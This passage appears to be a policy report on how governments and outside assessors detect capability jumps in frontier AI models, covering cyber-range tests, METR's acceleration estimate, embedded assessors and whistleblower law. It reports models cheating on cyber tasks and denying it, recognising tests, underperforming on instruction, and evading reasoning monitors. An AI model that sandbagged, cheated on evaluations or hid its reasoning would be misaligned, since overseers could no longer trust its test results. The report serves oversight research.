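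Anthropic appears to have gone along with the request. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted two occasions within a month when Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have Anthropic's model. OpenAI's response is less clear. Press reports suggested that AISI would not get OpenAI's new models early either, but the company declined to comment.

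Once a model is on general sale, AISI's staff can presumably use it like any customer. By then Britain has lost its head start, and the public version has its safeguards switched on. Mythos 5.1 was not on general sale, so AISI did not have customer access either.

An American review would delay the British one only slightly if both teams started within a few days of each other. If the United States used its whole window first, the delay would be a month. In the imaginary case with a release to partners on 1 May, American officials would start on 1 April and have 75 days before the attack, while AISI would start on 1 May and have 45. Going first is defensible, since a country would want to patch its own systems before more people have a powerful hacking tool. But American and British utilities run much of the same software, and a second skilled team might find flaws that the first one missed.

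On 11 October, 17 days after Politico's story, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had lifted the block, so American developers could again give AISI early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reports that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about the reversal. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the British government was preparing to call for tougher AI security and international regulation. For now, as in August, labs may share their models with AISI but are not obliged to. Washington could repeat its request before the next launch.

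### Is voluntary access better than compulsion?

Voluntary agreements are quick to make. CAISI's predecessor reached its first two within a year of the order that led to its creation, without waiting for Congress, and NIST describes the current agreements as flexible enough to keep up with the technology. The EU's approach has been slower, and its AI Office could not use its stronger powers until August 2026. So far, more models have been examined before release under the voluntary arrangements than under the EU's approach.

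Cooperation can also improve the quality of a test. A cooperative lab can give testers a version of the model without safeguards, explain how to get the best results from it, and lend them engineers when something breaks. A lab acting under a legal order might send only the model. Labs also benefit from cooperating, since government experts may find a dangerous flaw before customers do.

Government leverage, as well as trust, helps explain this record. The US government can restrict exports and choose its suppliers, and in June it showed that it could force a company to switch off two models within days. These powers give labs a reason to agree even to friendly requests. Britain has much less leverage, and a request from Washington was apparently enough to interrupt Britain's early access.

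Voluntary access can fail for the American agencies too. In June, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 during a supply chain dispute with Anthropic (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). Three weeks earlier, the president had put the same agency in charge of deciding which models were dangerous enough to need early review. A law requiring access would not prevent such disputes, but it could let testers keep their access while a dispute continued.

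Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge how well the system works. The Associated Press contrasted AI testing with car safety, where federal researchers crash cars into walls, publish the data and set national standards. The comparison is not quite fair, because crash data does not help anyone build a weapon, while a detailed account of how a model broke into a power station might. But the government could publish the framework's rules, or the number of models it had tested and how early it received them, without revealing such details.

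Even if testing were compulsory, the president's appointees would still run the agencies, so political control would remain. But a statute could at least specify who must receive the results. If that included Congress, the White House would break the law by withholding a finding from it, which it can now do legally.

The hardest weakness to fix is that testers can examine only the models they know about, so a lab that keeps a model secret never has to refuse a request from CAISI. Under the reporting rule that the US government introduced in 2023 and dropped in 2025, officials would at least have known that a large training run was coming.

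## Could government testers recognise a capability jump in a model they are given?

Once a lab hands over a model, government testers must work out how much better it is than earlier ones, often within days. In tests published in 2026, Britain's AISI measured large gains in hacking ability, but each time the lab had already announced the gain. AISI can evidently confirm a jump, though it is less clear that it could find one the lab had missed or kept secret.

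### How a pre-release test works

The lab chooses which version of the model to supply, often one with its safeguards switched off. The testers then choose the tasks. The AI Security Institute (AISI) used two kinds to test Claude Mythos Preview. Capture-the-flag challenges test one skill at a time by having a model break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In a cyber range, the model has to attack a whole simulated network. One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over.

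The next step is elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. Testers write instructions, connect the model to tools and decide how many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) it may use. More tokens let the model try more approaches. AISI allowed Mythos up to 100 million tokens per attempt at The Last Ones. It ran ten attempts because a model may fail once and succeed the next time.

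Testers interpret the scores by comparing them with human performance. AISI estimated that The Last Ones would take a person 20 hours. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, pays professionals to attempt many of its tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these professionals have about five years' relevant experience on average but no background in the particular project. A "two-hour task" is therefore one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours.

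Testers also run earlier models on the same tasks with the same token budget, because otherwise a higher score might reflect only the extra tokens. AISI gave some older models just 10 million tokens, so it can compare them with Mythos only up to that limit.

Finally, the testers report to the lab. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published the day the model was released, includes a summary of AISI's findings. A lab that receives the findings early enough can strengthen its safeguards or delay the launch.

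### What the published tests found

| Published in 2026 | Model and test | Result | Earlier model on the same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 April | Mythos Preview, The Last Ones | Solved in 3 of 10 attempts; 22 of 32 steps on average | Opus 4.6: never solved; 16 steps on average |
| 13 May | Newer version of Mythos Preview, two ranges | The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts; Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 | First version: 3 of 10; Cooling Tower never solved |
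| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, competition maths without written reasoning | Solves half of the problems that take a person 30.9 minutes | GPT-5.6 Sol: 3.6 minutes |
| 1 December | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy range | Solved in all 11 and all 12 completed runs | GPT-5.6 Sol: never solved |

AISI published its first Mythos results 48 days after Anthropic's staff began using the model widely. Mythos completed 73 per cent of the expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI called this a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

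It took longer to establish whether the step was ahead of the trend. In November 2025, AISI estimated that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, but it was unclear whether they marked a new trend or a single jump.

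The April test was less informative about utilities. The Cooling Tower range simulates an attack on operational technology, the equipment that runs physical machinery. Mythos did not complete it, but it got stuck in the ordinary computer network that comes first, so AISI could not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The newer version completed the range. Both ranges were easier than many real networks because they had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

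AISI built Zero Energy to be harder, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The network took five months to design, build and secure, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Both Astra models solved it the first time AISI tested them on it, with their cyber safeguards off. AISI's head, Henry de Zoete, said he had expected the range to last much longer.

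The range showed a clear gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and the Astra models, but AISI published the result late. In early August, OpenAI said it was delaying Astra because the model had reached critical hacking abilities in safety testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, described the earlier finding more cautiously, as an assessment that Astra might reach that level, and confirmed that the model had reached it. AISI published the Zero Energy results on 1 December. It may have briefed officials long before then, but if it began building the range after its April report, the range can hardly have been ready before mid-September, when Astra was already on sale. AISI was quicker with GPT-6.2 Astra, finishing its tests on 13 November, days before the launch.

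Scoring a cyber range only as solved or failed can also exaggerate a jump in capability. Suppose a model must get all 32 steps of an attack right at the first try, with the same chance of success at each. At 95 per cent per step it completes the attack 19 per cent of the time, and at 98 per cent it does so 52 per cent of the time. The danger to victims may rise just as sharply, but testers who want to know how fast the underlying skill is improving learn more from the average number of steps completed.

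Testers can still distinguish models by time and cost when every attempt succeeds. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra both succeeded in every attempt on Zero Energy, but the later model was nearly three times as fast. Its median successful attack took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

The American record is harder to judge. CAISI's published evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi K3 are weak evidence of how well it would spot a capability jump inside an American lab.

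### Why a score may be too low

AISI had four days with the pre-release GPT-6.2 Astra, enough to do a dozen runs in parallel and repeat some. With a model as slow as GPT-6 Astra, four days would allow only two rounds of typical length, so a technical fault in one would waste half the testing time. When AISI examined how well humans could monitor GPT-6 Astra, it could not complete the tests in which the model acts over many steps, and it told OpenAI that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis.

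Testers can lose time for reasons unrelated to the lab. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after reporting in August that its own test agents had acted against real people. OpenAI released Astra during the pause. AISI resumed most of this testing around 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

Short tests also give testers time for only a few attempts at each task. A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 35 per cent chance of failing ten times in a row, and testers might then record that it cannot do the task. An attacker could keep trying, and a hundred attempts would cost about $17,000 at the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs.

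Weak elicitation has a similar effect. Mythos was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens. The AI Security Institute expected it to do better with more, but nobody has published a figure for how much better. OpenAI likewise treats its results as a lower bound, since further training, longer runs or different tools could reveal more capability.

Refusals measurably affect test scores. On a test of practical biology knowledge, Astra scored 63 per cent, well below OpenAI's expert standard of 80 per cent. But Astra had declined to answer many questions, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90 per cent. The model's real ability lies somewhere between the two scores, so a government tester who had only the public version could not tell whether it met the standard.

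The version supplied may also be weaker than the one inside the lab. A month after AISI's first Mythos results, a newer version of the model doubled the success rate on The Last Ones and solved Cooling Tower for the first time, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). With so few attempts, luck could explain part of the difference. If the gain was real, a government that relied on the April test had an outdated picture of the model's capabilities by mid-May.

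A model might also recognise a test and behave differently. In an international review of AI safety, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Nobody knows how much this has lowered models' scores in any government's tests. In a related experiment, OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 85 to 69 per cent. The company concluded that it would probably not reliably catch a model that did this covertly. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment shows that it can underperform, but is not evidence that it does so without being told to.

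Testers can look for deliberate failure by reading the reasoning that a model writes out. METR used an AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning in 2025 and judged that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) adds that OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions made METR more confident in its results. Reading the reasoning is less dependable with Astra. AISI found that Astra followed instructions about what its written reasoning should contain 93 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found that Astra could do much harder maths without writing its reasoning down. The summaries of reasoning that AISI relied on were missing for up to 80 per cent of long simulated cyberattacks. A lab could easily fix this if the testers had time to report the problem and start again.

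### Exhausted tests and inflated scores

NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (23 July 2026) compared Kimi K3 with other models on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Less than six weeks later, OpenAI announced that Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, so the test could not reveal any further jump.

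The perfect score may have overstated Astra's ability. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then broke in using a different flaw it had learned about in training. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, so the jump was real. Government testers can make the same check, but they need a supply of new problems and must keep them out of training data.

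Models also cheat. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five frontier models AISI tested cheated on cyber tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. Cheating and remembered answers violate the assumption in Bova and colleagues' model that tests never raise a false alarm. If testers do not read through what a model did, they could report a jump that never happened, and officials might take the next warning less seriously.

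Harder tests cost more because people have to attempt them too. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 tasks, at 32 hours per attempt, would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million. That would be a tenth of CAISI's annual budget, not including the cost of designing the tasks and running the models.

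### METR's time horizons

METR tracks AI progress by time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in November 2026 that the horizon on METR's largely software-based tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour, though on an easier set of tasks.

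METR's original data, from 2019 to 2025, showed a doubling time of around seven months. At that rate the horizon grows a little more than threefold in a year, compared with tenfold at the new rate. In the five months that AISI spent on Zero Energy, the horizon would have become 2.6 times as long at the new rate. Test designers therefore have to aim well beyond the abilities of the best model available to them when they start.

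Kinniment and colleagues also argue that these gains are becoming harder to measure. Models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks, so human performance no longer gives them a standard to reach. The older tasks don't help much either, since most of those behind METR's original estimates took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

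Capability estimates are less certain for longer tasks. When METR published *Time Horizon 1.1* in January 2026, it had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. The upper limit for the time horizon of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate. At the current pace, models take more than four months to improve that much, so a real jump could fall within the margin of error. The measured trend also depends somewhat on the mix of tasks.

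Some valuable work has no answer that a computer can check. METR added tasks of this kind, and models are improving at them, but two results in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) suggest that models still fall short. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Experts have to grade such work by hand, which is slow, and they may disagree.

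This matters for detecting jumps because progress may be uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster improvement mainly in programming and maths, where labs can check answers automatically and so train models more easily. On another benchmark it found no similar acceleration, but it had too little earlier data to rule one out. A government with a new test has the same difficulty, because it can see that a model passes but has no earlier results to judge whether the pass came sooner than expected.

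### Detecting a gain in AI research

Tests of cyber and biological risk can miss a gain in a model's ability to do AI research, which would speed up progress in everything else. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical", its top level, for cybersecurity and "High" for biology, but judged that it had not reached High for AI self-improvement. These abilities can evidently advance separately, so a model could become much more useful for AI research while its cyber score barely moved.

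Hacking tests also measure a different kind of work from AI research. A model attacking a network has a fixed goal and can tell when it has succeeded, whereas an AI researcher has to interpret ambiguous results and decide when to give up on an idea.

Even a good test of research skill does not give the speed of research. If a model can do a share f of the work and does it s times as fast as people, the whole project speeds up by

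S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

If a model does 40 per cent of a lab's research ten times as fast as people did, research as a whole goes about 1.6 times as fast, because people still do the other 60 per cent at their old speed. If the model's share rises to 90 per cent, research goes 5.3 times as fast. A test of how quickly the model writes code could give the same score in both cases. This calculation leaves out shortages of computing power and assumes that people and models do not work in parallel, but testers would still need to know how the lab divides its work between them.

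A better test would give the model long, unfinished problems from real AI research and have experienced researchers grade the results without knowing whether a person or a model produced them. Testers could then compare teams working with the new model, with the previous one and with none, giving each team the same computing power. They would also need the lab's records of how quickly its earlier models had improved to tell a jump from ordinary progress. This would take weeks or months, much longer than the four days AISI had in November.

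METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came closest to recognising such a jump. METR had access to internal data and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained very uncertain about how to combine it. Government testers who receive only a model have none of that evidence.

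## What can outside assessors and employees inside the labs reveal?

METR had that evidence because Anthropic let METR staff work inside the company for eleven weeks. Assessors with this kind of access and a lab's own employees can learn of a new capability before any government tester receives the model. But none of them works for a government. Contracts limit what the assessors may pass on, and the law protects employees mainly when they report lawbreaking.

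### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR may have seen Mythos Preview before the US government heard of it. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR ran a pilot study of whether AI agents working inside labs might act against their developers' wishes. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos widely on 24 February, while the study was under way, but Anthropic may have given METR an older model at the start.

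In October, Anthropic gave a team from METR "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees now have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. METR will publish its risk assessments, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares the team to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Unlike those examiners, however, METR does not report to a regulator, which is the most important difference for a government.

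OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged similar access on 12 September. The agreements that followed on 16 November were narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research (which studies deceptive behaviour in models), Transluce (which builds tools for examining AI systems) and Goodfire (which studies models' inner workings). Each works within an agreed scope. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes this pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's pledge. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, though he welcomed the choice of assessors. His *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its promise of outside auditors under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

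| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff on site for six weeks |
| Subject | Risks from Anthropic's models | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Training, tests and internal use, within an agreed scope | Internal alignment tests |
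| Publication | METR publishes; Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Apollo publishes; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays | Transluce publishes on similar terms |

Neither company's programme appears to require anyone to tell a government what the assessors find. Officials would normally read the results when the public does, after any redactions and delays. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is reasonable for a security flaw that thieves could exploit, but briefing officials privately in the meantime would carry little of that risk.

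What assessors can reveal also depends on the scope of their review. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) covers internal use of models, which most reporting laws barely address. But its team will look for models that work against their developers, so a model that became far better at hacking while obeying every instruction could pass. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* likewise describes a review of alignment tests, so the team may have no reason to ask how quickly OpenAI's models are improving.

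Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so if OpenAI refuses it something important, Apollo can at least describe what was missing. METR had a comparable right at Anthropic and soon needed it.

### How METR measured Anthropic's acceleration

METR's assessment of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR's own list of the data, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), also includes measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, test scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model. No government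 routinely receives all of this information.

The published part of the method compares two rates of progress. METR measured how fast Anthropic's combined capability score rose before and after October 2025:

acceleration = rate since October 2025 ÷ rate from March 2024 to October 2025 ≈ 1.9

The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. At the central estimate, Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would have made in nearly two at its earlier pace. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4. Bot Mutiny relays two possible reasons for the difference. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later gain, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

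METR combined this estimate with evidence it could not publish to reach its overall figure of about two for well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. AP (2026) reported more simply that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's finding is narrower because it covers only well-specified tasks, and many important tasks are not well specified. The benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, and the earlier rate may have been unusually slow.

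METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. If progress doubled, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change, though it thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested to them it might soon.

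Adding recent unreleased models to the analysis raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. The internal models made that argument much harder to defend. A government that tested every model on the day of its release could still have missed this evidence.

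The public cannot check most of the case. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reported that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is plausible, since rivals could use a detailed account of how a lab doubled its pace, but it applies much less to officials who can keep the evidence secret. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so an official would know roughly what to ask for. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full report.

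METR depended on Anthropic in other ways. Midway through, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. That split is one of the four measures Chan and colleagues wanted labs to report confidentially to governments. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. One team member had been discussing a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

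METR published on 5 November, 85 days after it began and just over a year after the period of faster progress started. Nobody could have identified a new trend from its first few weeks. But if Anthropic was moving twice as fast, it made about as much progress in those 85 days as it would have made in 170 days at the old rate.

### What Anthropic's summary left out

The same investigation let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what it had written privately. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the fuller report that METR read in private was more tentative. Anthropic thought its central estimate of just below two was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.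 METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low. But it disagreed about whether those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which METR considered plausible. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further, writing that from her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's safety policy, the company already appeared to have passed the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

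On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold is met if the company either observes or expects a large enough speed-up. Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". An early-warning threshold should allow for forecasts, but the wording also meant that Anthropic did not have to concede that its July models might have met the threshold.

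Anthropic's August wording has some merit. If AI supplied four-fifths of a doubling, AI alone multiplied the pace by about 1.7 (2 divided by 1.2), which is less than two. But METR's attribution was a guess made later, and a reader of the public report could not have told whether Anthropic's own estimate was 1.2 or 1.97. That difference could matter more to an official deciding how urgently to prepare than whether the figure had passed two.

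Cal OES has the same problem with the summaries of internal risk that labs must send it. A lab could comply with an accurate sentence that leaves out the number and the doubts. Anthropic's case is a relatively good one, because the company recorded its doubts and showed them to an outsider. Even so, METR (2026) had already judged in May that an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR criticised the company for relying heavily on a staff survey whose small sample and broad questions provided little evidence about the overall risk.

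Some disagreements of this kind would remain even with more access. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not yet make standardised claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify. An assessor can check whether a reported score matches the lab's records. Checking whether the lab drew the right conclusion from the score is much harder, and other experts cannot help if the evidence stays secret.

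### Who can blow the whistle in California

A lab's employees can see what is happening inside it without being invited in. In the scenario by Wasil and colleagues, some employees were worried about runaway acceleration but did not know whom to tell. SB 53 partly addresses this problem, and LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains how.

California law already protected any employee who told a government agency that their employer was breaking the law, if they had reasonable cause to believe it. That protection now covers reports of SB 53 violations, so a software engineer could report that a lab had concealed a critical safety incident, ignored its own safety framework or made a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

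SB 53 goes further for "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It protects them when they report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the lab has broken no law. To be protected, the report must go to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include Cal OES, even though that office receives the labs' incident reports.

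Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel for these employees. The developer has to give the person who made a report monthly updates and inform its board every quarter. But nothing expressly stops the developer from trying to identify that person, and LawAI thinks it could often succeed.

LawAI welcomed the extension beyond lawbreaking but identified many gaps. The following bear most on early warning:

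- The law does not make clear who counts as a covered employee. The term might include everyone who works on information security, or only a small safety team.
- Contractors have no protection, although labs often use them to test models. Nor do outside evaluators, so SB 53 would not protect METR's team at Anthropic or Apollo's at OpenAI if they took a concern to an official.
- The danger must meet SB 53's high bar for a catastrophic risk, whereas New York's whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person.
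- Employees have no explicit protection if they go public, even when the danger is imminent.
- The state can fine a lab at most $10,000 for retaliating, compared with $1 million for other violations of SB 53.

In addition to the small fine, the law deters retaliation by letting employees sue for damages and ask a court to stop it, and by shifting part of the burden of proof to the employer. But in the *San Francisco Public Press* article *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics of the industry had sought.

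Employees may not know whether SB 53 applies to their company. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information. But the whistleblower rules cover more models than the reporting rules, because the definitions LawAI quotes refer to "foundation models" and set no computing threshold for the model itself. If Anthropic is a frontier developer, its staff may have protection when they report dangers from a Claude model too small to require a transparency report.

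### Federal and European protection

The United States protects private-sector whistleblowers mostly industry by industry. Separate laws protect workers at nuclear plants and airlines, but AI researchers had no equivalent at the start of 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law or a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger from AI. Congress had not passed it by early 2026.

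Some general federal laws could protect lab employees who report wrongdoing. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected securities fraud. It might protect a researcher who reported that a publicly traded lab had misled investors about what its models could do. The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to people, including contractors, who disclose a trade secret to an official in confidence, but only if their purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

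The European Union's protection is broader in some respects. The AI Act applies the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act, with protection from August 2026, and the AI Office has run an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025. The directive covers contractors as well as employees. It also covers relatives who might suffer retaliation, and LawAI notes that California's law does not. In some circumstances, including imminent danger to the public, it protects people who go to the press. But it protects only reports of breaches, including likely future ones, and a capability jump is not in itself a breach. National laws based on the directive may also be of little help to an engineer employed in San Francisco.

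### Can an employee report a jump that breaks no rule?

Employees inside the labs can sometimes reveal a capability. In California, this depends on the employee's job, the capability and how the lab has responded to it. The table assumes that the lab has met its reporting duties.

| What the employee has found | Protection for telling an official |
|---|---|
| A checkpoint can guide a novice through making a pathogen | Likely for a covered employee, if the lab's handling of it creates a specific and substantial danger |
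| A checkpoint might attack utilities without human direction | Possible for a covered employee, if the attack could cause mass casualties or more than $1 billion of damage |
| Criminals could direct the checkpoint to attack utilities | Doubtful, because the definition requires the model to act without meaningful human oversight |
| AI has doubled the pace of the lab's research | Doubtful, unless the employee can connect it to one of the listed dangers |
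| The lab has ignored a limit in its own framework | Likely for any employee, because this would violate SB 53 |

A lab could dismiss an employee without legal protection for speaking to an official, or sue them over a confidentiality agreement, even if speaking was not a crime. The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets would probably not apply if the employee suspected no violation of the law. Few employees will want to take these risks to report a benchmark result that their managers consider manageable.

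At the imaginary lab, an evaluator discovers on 23 March that a checkpoint can break into the software of water plants. The evaluator is probably a covered employee. If they reasonably believe that the model could cause a catastrophe on its own, they can report directly to a federal authority, a term broad enough that it probably includes CAISI and the NSA. A call that day would give officials 84 days' warning of the attack. If the evaluator used the lab's anonymous channel first and waited a month for an update, officials would have about 53 days.

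A protected report may still achieve little. LawAI found that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act when a lab has broken no law, and that no federal authority had established jurisdiction over these risks.

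## What can intelligence agencies find out?

An intelligence agency can learn about a foreign lab without the lab's consent. American agencies may spy on a company in Beijing, but US law gives OpenAI and Anthropic much of the protection it gives American citizens. The agencies therefore have more freedom to spy on Chinese labs, whose published models trail the American ones, than on American labs, where the next jump in capabilities will probably appear first.

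### What spying could show about a foreign lab

Governments do not publish how they spy on AI labs, so this table is an inference from what each method can do in general.

| Method | What it could show about hardware | What it could show about capability | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human sources | Chip numbers, suppliers, building plans | Test results, and what the staff make of them | Few people know the best results, and recruiting one may take years |
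| Intercepted communications | Orders and deliveries | Messages about a surprising result | Encryption, and staff who talk face to face |
| Satellite imagery | Buildings, power lines, cooling plant | Almost nothing | The same building can train a model or serve customers |
| Open sources | Tenders, company accounts, job adverts | Papers, and released models that anyone can test | The lab chooses what to publish and when |

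Hardware is much easier to see than capability. Suppose satellite images of a new data centre lead analysts to estimate that it holds 100,000 chips. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and the lab achieves 40 per cent of that, the site could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. The analysts would know that the lab could train a very large model, but not whether it had done so. Nor would the images show whether its researchers had found a method that needed only a third of the computing.

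A source inside the lab could settle the question by passing on one test report. A copy of the weights could also settle it, because the agency could then test the model itself. But a source who is not an evaluator might pass on only office gossip about a breakthrough, and the agency would have trouble telling that from real evidence.

### What the United States has shown it knows about Chinese labs

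The most detailed public evidence comes from models that Chinese companies have already released. The president's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate these models, according to NIST. Several Chinese labs publish their models' weights, so CAISI can run the models on rented chips without asking permission.

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the American frontier, roughly level with GPT-5 (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek's own results suggested that the model was about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. The difference came from benchmarks that DeepSeek had not reported, some of them private. On PortBench, CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting software tools in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent. CAISI had committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick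 unflattering ones afterwards. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly.

An official who relied on the company's figures would have thought DeepSeek six months closer to the frontier than CAISI did. That is useful knowledge, but it concerns a model the whole world already had. The eight months also separate two public releases, and the gap inside the labs may be different:

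internal lag = 8 months − time the Chinese lab held its model + time the American lab held its equivalent

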